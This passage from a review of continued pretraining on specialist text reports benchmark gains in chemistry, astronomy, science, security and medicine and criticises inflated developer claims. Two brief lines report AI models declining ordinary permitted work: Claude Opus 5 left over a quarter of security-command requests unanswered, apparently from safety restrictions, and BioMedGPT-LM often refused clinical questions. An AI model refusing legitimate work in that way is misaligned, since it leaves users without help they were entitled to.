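In *The Tokenization Bottleneck*, Kalamkar, Letcher and colleagues (2025) found that gains on notation can be much larger. Llama 3's token vocabulary suits ordinary writing, but it splits SMILES strings into fragments that often cut across meaningful parts of the molecule. Kalamkar and colleagues added 17,795 tokens, nearly all of them common pieces of molecules, which cut the typical length of a SMILES string from 41 tokens to 10. They then trained Llama 3 8B on about 16 billion tokens, half of them general web text and much of the rest chemical patents.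 For comparison, they trained another copy on the same data with the original vocabulary.

| Task | Test items | Starting model | Continued pretraining | With added vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical name to SMILES, exact matches | 2,993 | 0.03% | 4.6% | 56.6% |
| Product of a reaction, exact matches | 4,062 | 0.05% | 4.9% | 61.7% |
| SMILES to chemical name, exact matches | 2,993 | 0% | 0.2% | 5.7% |
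| SMILES to molecular formula, exact matches | 2,993 | 0.7% | 11.9% | 2.6% |
| Whether a drug enters the brain, F1 | 197 | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Solubility in water, typical error (lower is better) | 112 | 1.95 | 5.42 | 5.68 |

When converting chemical names to SMILES, the starting model got one of 2,993 items right. Ordinary continued pretraining raised that to 139, and the added vocabulary raised it to 1,695. On this task, how the model split up text mattered far more than the text it was trained on. The low starting scores were not mainly due to formatting errors, since the starting model wrote valid SMILES in about 85% of its answers when predicting reaction products, but only two of those answers were correct.

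However, the new vocabulary made the model worse at giving a molecular formula, probably because the task requires counting atoms and a single new token can contain several. Both trained versions also got worse at predicting numerical properties such as solubility. Improvement on one kind of chemistry task therefore does not reliably predict improvement on another, even when both use the same notation.

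The training mix also limits what these figures show about raw text. A tenth of the tokens came from collections of solved chemistry tasks and descriptions of molecules, and the test came from one of those collections. Kalamkar and colleagues kept the test items out of training, but the model still practised the same kinds of task. The gain over the starting model therefore combines the effects of continued pretraining and something close to supervised fine-tuning. The comparison between the two vocabularies is still fair, because both models trained on the same mix.

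### Astronomy: from losses to gains

In astronomy, one group developed a series of models and tested them all on essentially the same questions. The early models did worse than the models they were trained from and the later ones did better, so comparing them gives some idea of why the results differ.

The test contains 4,425 four-option multiple-choice questions. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro generated them from 885 review articles, and astronomers checked hundreds of them. The questions mainly test recall of facts and are about as hard as the general exams that American doctoral students take. Two astronomers each answered about a hundred questions, spending roughly 30 seconds per question, and scored about 68%.

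| Starting model and training text | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, abstracts | 51.3 | 43.5 | −7.8 |
| Llama 2 7B, abstracts, introductions and conclusions | 51.3 | 44.3 | −7.0 |
| Llama 3 8B, abstracts, introductions and conclusions | 72.0 | 71.9 | −0.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, summaries of whole papers | 72.0 | 72.3 | +0.3 |
| Llama 2 70B, abstracts, introductions and conclusions | 73.9 | 76.0 | +2.1 |
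| Llama 3.1 8B, full papers, textbooks and Wikipedia, then fine-tuning and merging | 72.9 | 80.9 | +8.0 |

The first five rows come from *AstroMLab 2* by Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024). They tested the AstroLLaMA models, which colleagues had released earlier without such a test, and trained larger ones in the same way. They measured knowledge without the effects of fine-tuning by showing each base model two solved examples and a new question, then checking which answer letter, A to D, the model gave the highest probability.

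After continued pretraining, the share of questions that Llama 2 7B could answer, corrected for guessing, fell from 35% to about 25%. Llama 3 8B's score held steady and Llama 2 70B's rose a little. Pan and colleagues attribute the losses to forgetting, which affected the smallest model most. They also found that better text helped, with training on summaries of whole papers giving slightly higher scores than training on extracts. In early trials, even training on the full text of the papers did not raise an 8-billion-parameter model above its starting score.

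Fine-tuning caused a further problem when Pan and colleagues turned their models into chat assistants, using about 30,000 conversations, only a third of them about astronomy. When the 70-billion-parameter assistant had to explain its reasoning and give an answer, it scored 64.7%, 6 points below Meta's own assistant of the same size. When the researchers instead took the letter to which it gave the highest probability as its answer, it scored 75.4%, 4 points above Meta's. The assistant had kept its astronomical knowledge but had become worse at following the test's instructions.

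*Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy* (de Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) describes the team's next model, AstroSage. They changed almost everything about how they trained it. They used the full text of about 250,000 papers instead of extracts, and added nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some 800 textbooks, for a total of 3.3 billion tokens. They left out the review articles on which the test questions were based. They trained the model on the text twice, in passages of up to 8,192 tokens, whereas they had trained the earlier 8-billion-parameter models on theirs once, in passages of up to 512. The learning rate was 7.5 times as high. Continued pretraining took about 15,000 processor-hours, compared with 32 for the earlier models of that size, though on different chips.

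De Haan and colleagues also made the fine-tuning much larger. A language model wrote more than 11 million questions and answers from the training papers, and they kept the 8.8 million that got a perfect score in another round of automatic grading. Finally, they merged the result with Meta's assistant, which made up a quarter of the mix. The merged model scored 80.9%, 8.0 points above its starting model and level with GPT-4o.

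The merging probably added little astronomy knowledge, since the score was nearly the same when the researchers skipped it and instead trained the model on unrelated multiple-choice questions in the right format. The gain therefore probably came from the raw text and the fine-tuning, but the reported results don't separate their effects. The model trained on nearly twice as many tokens in fine-tuning as in continued pretraining, and much of the fine-tuning material was questions about the same papers. The textbooks may well have mattered, since papers alone had failed here, as they had for Shao and colleagues in mathematics.

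In *AstroMLab 4*, de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025) then applied a similar training method to Llama 3.1 70B. They mixed in some general web text to reduce forgetting and added worked reasoning to the fine-tuning. They also removed test questions that made sense only to someone with a particular paper at hand, which left 3,846 questions.

| Starting model | Before | After | Change | Errors removed |
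|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7 | 81.9 | +6.2 | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.5 | 89.0 | +6.5 | 37% |

On the cleaned test, the smaller model's gain is 6.2 points instead of 8.0. Its advantage seems to have been larger on questions tied to particular papers, perhaps because its training text included many of the studies the reviews discuss. The 6.2-point gain is probably the better estimate of what it learned about astronomy in general. The larger model started with a higher score and gained just as much, so a strong starting model does not always mean a small gain. In the German medical study, the largest model gained least, but it was not trained on millions of practice questions.

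General models have improved by more than either gain. On the cleaned test, Llama 2 7B scored 51.1% and Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size from the following year, scored 75.2%. By late 2025, several general models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, scored within half a point of the larger AstroSage model, and Gemini 3.0 Flash was slightly ahead at 90.3%. AstroSage was still much cheaper to run than most of them.

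### Training on several sciences at once

Among models with published figures, Intern-S1 was trained on the most scientific text. The team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (*Intern-S1*, 2025) started from Qwen3, a general model with 235 billion parameters, and trained it on 5 trillion tokens. More than 2.5 trillion of these were scientific, over 700 times the size of AstroSage's collection. The scientific text covered mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology, earth science and materials science. The team used classifiers to find it in web pages and converted large numbers of scientific documents to text. Human checkers found that about half of the web text the classifiers selected was from the intended field, compared with 2% before selection, so the scientific total may include a good deal of other material.

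Intern-S1 scored higher than Qwen3 on all four general text tests that the team reports for both models.

| Test | Qwen3 235B | Intern-S1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.1 | 77.3 | +6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning) | 82.2 | 83.5 | +1.3 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 81.5 | 86.0 | +4.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 85.0 | 86.7 | +1.7 |

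The largest gain, 6.2 points, is on the science test, GPQA Diamond, as one would expect if the scientific text helped. But the test has only 198 questions, so the gain amounts to about 12 more correct answers.

These comparisons do not isolate the effect of the scientific text. Nearly half of the added text was not scientific. The team also trained the model on images, gave it a separate way of splitting molecular notation into tokens, and put it through reinforcement learning on more than 1,000 kinds of task. Any of these could have raised the scores. The notation change is an especially plausible cause in chemistry, given how much a new vocabulary improved Llama 3. A clean test would put Qwen3 through the same stages with general text in place of the scientific text, which would cost roughly as much as building Intern-S1 again.

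From earlier runs, the team forecast a final training loss of about 1.16, close to the actual value of between 1.17 and 1.18. The forecast did not cover scores on science questions.

The laboratory followed Intern-S1 in 2026 with Intern-S1-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. The new model is several times larger, so a higher score than Intern-S1's would not show how much its scientific text had helped either.

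## Developers' before-and-after reports in computer security

Continued pretraining on security text has raised average scores on security tests by about 3 to 5 percentage points. These gains are close to those in medicine and far below those in mathematics and code. When developers also fine-tuned their models on security questions, average scores rose by about 6 to 14 points.

Almost all of these tests measure knowledge or analysis. Many draw on three public reference works: a list of known software vulnerabilities, a catalogue of the types of weakness that cause them, and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use. Developers also train on these works, which raises the risk of contamination.

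### Three models trained on raw text

*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Cisco's Foundation-Sec-8B. Its developers collected 4 tebibytes of web pages, kept about 0.6% of it as clean security text, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on the resulting 5.1 billion tokens. For *Primus* (2025), Yu, Chiang and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro trained the instruct version of the same Llama model on two passes through 2.8 billion tokens. For *RedSage* (2026), Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen3 8B on 11.7 billion tokens of filtered web pages, with some general text mixed in, and then on up to 0.85 billion tokens from hand-picked sources.

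All three teams tested their models before any security fine-tuning and included five solved examples with each question. The scores below are percentages unless marked otherwise.

| Test | Foundation-Sec-8B | Primus | RedSage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-intelligence questions (CTI-MCQ) | 62.3 → 66.2 (+3.9) | 64.2 → 66.8 (+2.6) | 68.8 → 71.0 (+2.2) |
| Matching vulnerabilities to weakness types (CTI-RCM) | 63.0 → 72.0 (+9.0) | 59.1 → 67.8 (+8.7) | 63.5 → 78.4 (+14.9) |
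| General security questions (CyberMetric) | 84.8 → 84.8 (0) | 85.6 → 86.6 (+1.0) | 92.0 → 92.6 (+0.6) |
| General security questions (SecBench) | 73.5 → 72.3 (−1.2) | – | 82.8 → 81.8 (−1.1) |
| General security questions (SecEval) | – | 49.7 → 50.1 (+0.4) | 75.6 → 75.8 (+0.2) |
| Professional certificate questions (CISSP) | – | 70.7 → 72.3 (+1.6) | – |
| Identifying attack techniques (CTI-ATE, F1) | – | 27.2 → 31.4 (+4.2) | – |
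| Rating severity (CTI-VSP, average error, lower is better) | – | 1.27 → 1.09 | – |
| Computer security questions (MMLU) | – | – | 83.0 → 87.0 (+4.0) |
| Questions on attack techniques (MAET) | – | – | 93.8 → 94.0 (+0.2) |
| Questions on weakness types (CWET) | – | – | 92.7 → 93.2 (+0.5) |
| True or false statements about vulnerabilities (KCV) | – | – | 75.1 → 87.2 (+12.1) |

Much of the improvement comes from one task, CTI-RCM, in which the model reads a description of a vulnerability and names the underlying type of weakness from a catalogue of more than 900. All three models gained 9 to 15 points on it, while most of their other gains were below 4. This task and the true-or-false test account for four fifths of RedSage's average gain of 3.8 points. The model's scores on the other seven tests rose by about 1 point on average.

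Public vulnerability records often include the weakness type, so a model could score well on CTI-RCM by remembering individual records. The evidence that this happens is mixed. When Yu and colleagues trained only on their hand-picked collection, more than half of which was vulnerability data, the score rose by 1.9 points. Filtered web text alone raised it by 7.7 points, although such text can contain copies of the same records. In RedSage, hand-picked text helped more, raising the score by 15.1 points on its own, compared with 4.1 for web pages alone.

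Two teams report their gains in ways that make them look larger. Yu and colleagues report a 15.88% improvement in an aggregate score, which they computed by adding the scores on six tests, subtracting the average error on the severity test, and taking the relative change in the total. Half of the improvement comes from the severity test, whose error isn't on the same scale as the other scores. The average gain on the other six tests was 3.1 points. Kassianik and colleagues report a 14.29% gain on CTI-RCM, which is also a relative change and corresponds to 9 points.

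In tests by Suryanto and colleagues, the choice of starting model mattered more than the specialist text. Foundation-Sec-8B, a Llama model further trained on 5 billion tokens of security text, averaged 76.9%, compared with 75.4% for the original Llama model. The Qwen3 8B base model scored 80.8% without any extra security training.

Suryanto and colleagues also wrote 30,000 multiple-choice questions from their hand-picked collection. Even on these questions, which came directly from its training text, RedSage scored only 0.8 points above its starting model. The gain may be small partly because they trained gently, with a single pass and a learning rate one twentieth of the peak rate used for MiST, a 2026 model with larger gains. Both RedSage and Foundation-Sec-8B also showed some forgetting. RedSage's average on six general tests fell by 1.6 points, and Foundation-Sec-8B lost 2.4 points on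 MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

### MiST and its uneven gains

Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) at the company Dream gathered only 65 million tokens of public security material for *MiST*, including vulnerability records, official guidance and threat reports. They used a language model to rewrite this material as textbook chapters, blog posts, paraphrases, short questions and answers, and explanations of technical ratings. With about 4% general instruction data added, the training text came to 976 million tokens. They trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on it for two passes, then fine-tuned the models on 1.55 billion tokens of conversations, 23% of them about security. Finally, they trained the models on general preferences between answers.

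The 8B model's average over 13 tests rose from 48.6% to 61.7%, and the 32B model's from 54.6% to 63.2%. The last column below shows how much the 8B model gained from mid-training with the same fine-tuning, before the preference stage.

| Test | Qwen3 8B → MiST 8B | Qwen3 32B → MiST 32B | Mid-training alone, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying attack techniques (ATE) | 9.4 → 57.3 (+47.9) | 26.0 → 55.2 (+29.2) | +15.7 |
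| Threat-intelligence questions (CTI-MCQ) | 58.2 → 79.3 (+21.1) | 68.4 → 82.7 (+14.3) | +4.8 |
| Matching vulnerabilities to weakness types (CTI-RCM) | 53.5 → 73.9 (+20.4) | 65.9 → 76.3 (+10.4) | +7.1 |
| Choosing defensive measures (RMS) | 5.5 → 25.7 (+20.2) | 6.3 → 28.3 (+22.0) | +2.0 |
| Further threat-intelligence questions (CKT) | 75.2 → 86.0 (+10.8) | 80.2 → 89.4 (+9.2) | +3.0 |
| Questions on attack techniques (MAET) | 83.8 → 94.3 (+10.5) | 89.5 → 95.4 (+5.9) | +1.0 |
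| Naming the group behind an attack (TAA) | 15.0 → 24.6 (+9.6) | 15.2 → 26.4 (+11.2) | +1.8 |
| Detecting vulnerable code, direct answer (PrimeVul) | 2.0 → 10.0 (+8.0) | 4.0 → 8.6 (+4.6) | +11.1 |
| Questions on weakness types (CWET) | 87.5 → 93.7 (+6.2) | 91.9 → 94.1 (+2.2) | +2.3 |
| Computer security questions (MMLU) | 78.0 → 83.4 (+5.4) | 84.8 → 84.8 (0) | −1.5 |
| General security questions (SecEval) | 66.7 → 71.5 (+4.8) | 72.7 → 76.0 (+3.3) | +3.2 |
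| True or false statements about vulnerabilities (KCV) | 84.5 → 87.3 (+2.8) | 88.8 → 89.4 (+0.6) | +8.8 |
| Detecting vulnerable code, with written reasoning (PrimeVul) | 13.0 → 15.0 (+2.0) | 16.0 → 15.0 (−1.0) | +3.7 |
| **Average** | 48.6 → 61.7 (+13.1) | 54.6 → 63.2 (+8.6) | +4.8 |

Gains differed greatly between tasks. Without the attack-technique task, which had the largest gain, the 8B model's average gain would be 10.2 points and the 32B model's 6.9. At the low end, both models' scores barely changed on vulnerable code when they had to write out their reasoning.

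The scores on vulnerable code are also low in absolute terms. Each PrimeVul item is a pair of nearly identical functions, one with a real flaw and one with that flaw repaired, and the model must classify both correctly to score. Flipping a coin for each function would score 25% on average, so all the PrimeVul scores in the table are below chance. Giving the same answer every time would score 0%. A model that rises from 2% to 10% gives the same answer to both functions less often, but it still can't reliably tell the flawed function from the repaired one.

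The 8B comparison is also mismatched, because Ovadia and colleagues trained their model from the Qwen3 8B base model but compared it with the instruction-trained version. When they applied the same training to the instruction-trained version, it reached 60.4%, a gain of 11.8 points over its starting model, compared with 13.1 in the mismatched comparison. The 32B comparison doesn't have this problem, because they trained that model from the same kind of instruction-trained model they compared it with.

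Neither model showed signs of forgetting general skills. The 8B model's average on four general tests rose from 82.5% to 85.8% and the 32B model's from 89.1% to 90.7%, probably because more than three quarters of the fine-tuning data was general.

### How much came from fine-tuning

Most of MiST's improvement came after mid-training. The 8B model averaged 57.6% when Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned it without mid-training, and 62.4% when they mid-trained it first. The 4.8-point difference is the best estimate of what the specialist text added, and it is not much larger than the gains from raw text in the earlier models. On the attack-technique task, fine-tuning without mid-training raised the score from 9.4% for the ordinary Qwen3 assistant to about 44%. Part of that rise may come from learning the right answer format.

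Vulnerable code was the exception, where fine-tuning alone left the direct-answer score at 2.9% and adding mid-training raised it to 14.0%. But on the true-or-false test, much of the gain from mid-training reversed a drop, since the version with fine-tuning alone had scored about 8 points below the Qwen3 assistant.

IBM fine-tuned its CyberPal 2.0 models without any continued pretraining. In *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models*, Levi, Ohayon and colleagues (2026) used a language model to expand hundreds of thousands of security questions and answers into step-by-step explanations, using formats designed with experts and material from web searches. They trained four models on these explanations and tested each on nine sets of questions.

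| Model | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 65.2 | 72.7 | +7.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.9 | 80.4 | +14.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 69.6 | 81.8 | +12.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.9 | 80.3 | +9.5 |

Five of the nine tests came from earlier work by the same research group. The 8B model gained an average of 11.7 points on the other four, so the improvement wasn't limited to the group's own tests. The size of the gain depends heavily on the starting model, however. As with MiST, Levi and colleagues trained the Qwen models from base versions but compared them with instruction-trained ones. In a smaller trial on three tests, the 8B model gained 15.2 points when training started from the base version and 5.6 when it started from the instruction-trained version used for comparison. Ovadia and colleagues found that the choice of starting version made a difference of less than 2 points, perhaps because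 their training included a long stage before fine-tuning.

As in the OctoThinker project, some of the benefit appeared only after further training. Ovadia and colleagues fine-tuned the ordinary Qwen3 models and the finished MiST models on PrimeVul's own training examples. With direct answers, Qwen3 8B rose from 2.2% to 2.8%, while MiST 8B rose from 10.3% to 16.3%. Qwen3 32B rose from 4.7% to 5.2%, and MiST 32B from 8.6% to 16.4%. An evaluator who had fine-tuned only the ordinary Qwen3 models would have seen little improvement with direct answers and underestimated what the same fine-tuning could do after mid-training. Reinforcement learning on three other security tasks also produced higher accuracy throughout when it started from MiST 8B rather than Qwen3 8B. The best PrimeVul score after all this training was 21.3%, below the 25% expected from coin flips.

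### Rewritten text against raw text

Ovadia and colleagues tested whether rewriting the text was worthwhile by training the same 8B base model on about 2.4 billion tokens of raw security text, which combined their own source material with the Primus collection. This raw collection was more than twice the size of the rewritten one. After the same fine-tuning, the model beat the ordinary Qwen3 assistant but did worse than MiST on nearly every test.

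The results also include Qwen3-8B-Primus, which averaged 53.2% and is probably the model trained on the raw text. If so, the raw text lowered the average, because fine-tuning alone had reached 57.6%. That would fit the poor results from training on scientific papers alone. The training settings, which the team kept the same for both collections, may also have suited the rewritten text better. The experiment is good evidence that this rewritten collection was better than this raw one, but it doesn't show that raw text is useless.

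No single style of rewriting explains the advantage. A model trained only on paraphrases averaged 60.3%, and one trained only on the textbook chapters and blog posts, which had more than three times as many tokens, averaged 59.2%. Removing any one style from the full mix lowered the average by 1.4 to 2.8 points.

### Contamination checks

The MiST team did more than most to prevent contamination. Before generating any text, they removed the vulnerability records used in CTI-RCM and the code that overlapped with PrimeVul's test and validation sets. They kept the multiple-choice format out of the synthetic data so that the models would not simply practise the style of the tests. They also deleted every training example that shared a run of 13 consecutive words with a test. In all, this removed about 3.8% of the examples.

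Ovadia and colleagues say that these checks can miss paraphrased test material and cannot rule out contamination completely. This weakness matters more for MiST than for models trained on raw text, because the team made its training data by rewriting text. A passage that shares its source with a test question can be reworded so that the filter misses it. The team recommends further tests with private questions or questions about events after the training data ends.

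Mid-training still added 7.1 points on CTI-RCM after the team had removed the tested records. This eases the earlier doubt about that test and suggests that models can learn to recognise weakness types without memorising the answers. The gains on ATT&CK questions are harder to interpret, because the catalogue was both a training source and the subject of the questions. A model that has learned a public catalogue has gained real knowledge, but its score is weaker evidence of how it would handle unfamiliar material.

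### Comparison with larger and newer models

Ovadia and colleagues also ran general models and other security models on the same 13 tests. They turned off the reasoning mode of any model that had one.

| Model | Kind | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | General | 48.6 |
| Primus 8B | Security | 50.6 |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | Security | 53.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | General | 54.6 |
| RedSage 8B | Security | 56.5 |
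| Qwen3 235B | General | 58.1 |
| CyberPal 2.0 20B | Security | 58.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | General | 61.2 |
| MiST 8B | Security | 61.7 |
| MiST 32B | Security | 63.2 |

The 235B Qwen3 model, which has about 29 times as many parameters as the 8B model, scored 9.5 points higher. Security training raised the 8B model's score by 13.1 points and took only 57 processor-hours across all its stages. That is a substantial benefit for an organisation that must run a small model on its own computers.

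The table is much weaker evidence that specialist training takes a model beyond what general models can do. GPT-5.4-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, came within 2 points of the better MiST model. It scored 53.2% on the attack-technique task, where MiST 8B had gained nearly 48 points to reach 57.3%, and it beat both MiST models at naming the group behind an attack. The general models might have scored higher with reasoning turned on. The larger MiST model also gained less than the smaller one, which suggests that the same text would add even less to a leading model, though none of these studies tested this.

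### From knowledge to practical tasks

Ovadia and colleagues describe their results for MiST as evidence of better knowledge and structured analysis. They say that they did not comprehensively test it on operational work such as using tools, analysing logs or completing long tasks on its own. A model can know what a type of attack is called but still be unable to carry one out, because that takes planning, working software, and the ability to notice and correct mistakes over many steps.

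Levi and colleagues tested CyberPal 2.0 on several tasks closer to a security analyst's work, with mixed results. All four models improved by 3 to 9 points at choosing which attack technique a real threat report described. On a separate test of reasoning about threat reports, the 4B model rose from 6.0% to 19.4% and the 14B model from 43.5% to 45.1%, but the 8B model fell from 42.9% to 38.6%. The models also became more likely to write insecure code. The 8B model, for example, avoided known insecure practices in 70.9% of cases, down from 79.6%, though some of that drop may come from starting with a base model that had not had general safety training.

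The most practical comparison for models with continued pretraining covers a single step, turning a request in plain English into a command for security software. In *KaliBench*, Li, Suryanto and colleagues (2026) gave models 5,000 such requests. A command counted as correct only if the program and every setting were right. In a second version, each model also received the documentation for 20 programs, including the right one.

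| Model | Correct without documentation | Correct with documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 12.5% | 62.7% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B Instruct | 14.7% (+2.2) | 56.2% (−6.5) |
| Primus 8B, merged with Llama | 16.3% (+3.8) | 65.2% (+2.5) |
| Qwen3 8B | 18.3% | 73.1% |
| RedSage 8B, fine-tuned | 19.7% (+1.4) | 67.2% (−5.9) |

The security models did slightly better than the general models without the documentation, but two of the three did worse with it. Specialist training had probably weakened those two models' ability to follow instructions or use long documents. Differences in fine-tuning may explain part of either gap. RedSage's gain was small even though its training text included documentation for the same family of tools. Li and colleagues, some of whom had also built RedSage, then trained it directly on examples of the task, and its score without documentation rose from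 19.7% to 32.2%.

Giving the two general 8B models documentation raised their scores by about 50 points, more than ten times the gain from any of the specialist training. Without documentation, newer general models also did far better than the 8B models. GPT-5.6-Sol got 61.7% of the commands right. Claude Opus 5 got 44.0%, but it left more than a quarter of the requests unanswered, apparently because of safety restrictions.

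None of the reports on Foundation-Sec-8B, Primus, RedSage or MiST gives a before-and-after result on a multi-step security task. Such tests exist for other kinds of training. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) compares Qwen3 models with versions fine-tuned on records of successful attempts at capture-the-flag exercises, practice puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string. It tests the models on 340 exercises from three public collections. OpenAI's worst-case tests of its gpt-oss models also included practical security exercises. Neither project isolates the effect of continued pretraining on specialist text.

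The single-command scores don't measure how continued pretraining affects whole operations. Errors build up over a long task, which would make a small gain at each step less useful, but a model can also read error messages and try again. The effect on whole operations could therefore be smaller or larger than the effect on single commands. Measuring it would require running the starting model and the trained model on the same exercises with the same tools.

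## Independent re-tests against the starting model

Most of the gains that developers had announced for medical models disappeared when independent researchers tested these models and their starting models on the same questions. In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025) tested ten medical language models and two medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Only a few of the twelve beat their starting models more often than they lost to them, and in most comparisons the medical model tied or lost.

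### Matched pairs, tuned prompts and statistical tests

Jeong and colleagues compared each medical model only with its own starting model. Three of the nine developers' reports they checked did not include this comparison.

The researchers also chose the prompt separately for each model. The prompt was the layout of the question and answer options, plus any solved examples before them. For each test with examples, they combined 11 layouts with 10 sets of three examples and tried all 110 combinations on practice questions. Each model then took the real test with the prompt that had given it the best practice score.

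Finally, Jeong and colleagues checked whether each difference in accuracy could be due to chance. They drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they had a new test of the same length, and computed the difference on it. They repeated this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the differences were all above zero, they counted a win for the medical model, if all were below zero, a loss, and otherwise a tie. They say that none of the nine developers' reports included a test for statistical significance.

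The language models answered two kinds of question. Knowledge questions came mostly from medical exams and research abstracts. Clinical-note questions were about real patient records, for example whether a patient had diabetes or what an abbreviation meant.

| Questions and set-up | Comparisons | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, no examples | 89 | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
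| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 75 | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Medical images, no examples | 16 | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images, three examples | 16 | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning | 26 | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 75 | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
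| Medical images, after fine-tuning | 6 | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The medical models did worst on clinical notes when the prompt included three solved examples, but this result comes from only 30 comparisons, of which they won 8, tied 5 and lost 17. Five of the eight tests were left out because their notes were too long to fit in a prompt alongside solved examples.

Many of the losses came from models failing to give a usable answer. BioMedGPT-LM, for example, lost all eight comparisons on clinical notes when the prompt included no examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers restricted its output to the answer letters, it won four of the eight. When they restricted every model this way, losses on knowledge questions without examples in the prompt fell from 34.8% to 14.6%, and wins rose from 9.0% to 16.9%. Medical training had therefore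 damaged the models' knowledge less than it appears from the table, but it still hadn't improved most of them.

The study also covers more than continued pretraining. The three Med42 models and Clinical-Camel were trained partly on exam questions and conversations, and OpenBioLLM's developers didn't disclose the training data for its two models. Only four of the ten language models (two versions of Meditron, BioMistral and BioMedGPT-LM) were trained mainly on papers and guidelines. With three examples in the prompt, these four won 6 of their 52 comparisons on knowledge questions (all 6 by BioMistral), tied 20 and lost 26. Their results support continued pretraining no more strongly than those of the whole group.

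After Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned both models in each pair on the practice questions for each test, the medical models scored an average of 1.6 percentage points higher than their starting models on medical knowledge, with no losses. The biomedical text had apparently taught them something useful that prompting alone did not bring out. But the gain was small and didn't extend to clinical notes, where nine in ten comparisons were ties. The researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, so full fine-tuning might have produced different results.

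### How a fixed prompt creates a gain

Jeong and colleagues then measured how much the results would have been inflated if they had tuned the prompt only for the medical model and given the same prompt to its starting model. Clinical-Camel, a 70-billion-parameter model built from Llama 2, had won none of its 11 comparisons and lost four on knowledge questions with three examples in the prompt. With the shared prompt, it won six and lost none.

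The two models were the same as before. On one test, their best prompts differed mainly in punctuation, apart from the choice of examples. Clinical-Camel did best with asterisks around the word "Question" and an equals sign after it, while Llama 2 did best with hash signs before the word and a colon after it.

For example, suppose two models know the same amount of medicine, and each scores 60% with the layout that suits it and 56% with the layout that suits the other. A developer who tunes the layout for the new model and reuses it for the old one will record 60% against 56% and report a 4-point gain that comes entirely from the layout.

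Chance produces larger gaps between two models' scores when the test is small. If the test has 100 questions and the models get different results on 20 of them, chance alone will typically produce a gap of about 4.5 points in either direction. A developer who counts any lead as an improvement will record some gains that are only noise.

The study's conclusion reversed when Jeong and colleagues took both shortcuts, tuning prompts only for the medical models and counting any lead as a win. The medical models' win rate without examples in the prompt rose from 9.0% to 74.2% on medical knowledge, from 28.0% to 60.0% on clinical notes, and from 6.3% to 62.5% on images. These effects cast the most doubt on the gains of 1 to 5 points that developers commonly report in medicine and security. They are much less likely to explain the gains of 20 points or more in mathematics, where the same pattern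 appears across many models and two kinds of test.

### How the wrong baseline creates a gain

Belmadani, Favre and colleagues (2025) responded to Jeong and colleagues in *Adaptation des connaissances médicales pour les grands modèles de langue*, arguing that general models have already been trained on a great deal of English medical text, so a fairer test would use a language less common in their training data. They trained three versions of Mistral 7B on about a billion words of French medical text. The trained base version did significantly better than the original on 87% of 15 tests.

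| Starting model | Questions translated into French | Questions written in French |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base version | 0.9 → 36.0 (+35.1) | 4.0 → 33.5 (+29.5) |
| Mistral 7B, instruct version | 40.0 → 43.0 (+3.1) | 27.1 → 36.5 (+9.3) |
| BioMistral, already trained on English medicine | 41.4 → 35.1 (−6.3) | 30.1 → 32.8 (+2.7) |

The 35-point gain in the first row is misleading. Random guessing would have scored 20% or more on the translated questions, so a lack of medical knowledge can't explain a score of 0.9%. The base model evidently failed to give answers that the scoring software could recognise. Training fixed that problem, and the improvement looked like medical learning. But Mistral's instruct version, which had no extra medical training, scored 40.0%, 4 points more than the medically trained base model.

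The instruct version is a better starting point for measuring what the text added, and the gains over it are believable. One is a gain of 9.4 points on 2,156 questions based on French Wikipedia articles, a set large enough to rule out noise as the explanation. On translated questions, the average gain across ten tests was 3.1 points, but the score on one test fell by nearly 20 points, to about the level of guessing. Scores on the other nine rose by an average of 5.6 points.

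Belmadani and colleagues have evidence that medical text in another language can help, though far less than their headline result suggests. They did not train a model on ordinary French text for comparison. Doll and colleagues ran that comparison in German and found that training on ordinary text accounted for nearly half the gain.

A poorly chosen baseline can also hide a gain from specialist training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones, but it warns that this does not show that medical fine-tuning is ineffective. The models also differed in age, size and overall ability. A medical model built from an old starting model can score lower than a new general model even if its medical training helped a great deal.

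### French medicine with a newer starting model

A year later, Mannion, Macaire and colleagues ran a similar experiment on four newer models in *Is Biomedical Specialization Still Worth It?* (2026). They collected about 880 million words (1.95 billion tokens) of French biomedical text, nearly all of it scientific. They trained Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters on this text and merged each result with its starting model. The scores below are averages over seven sets of medical questions in French, weighted by the number of questions in each.

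| Starting model | Before | After continued pretraining | After merging |
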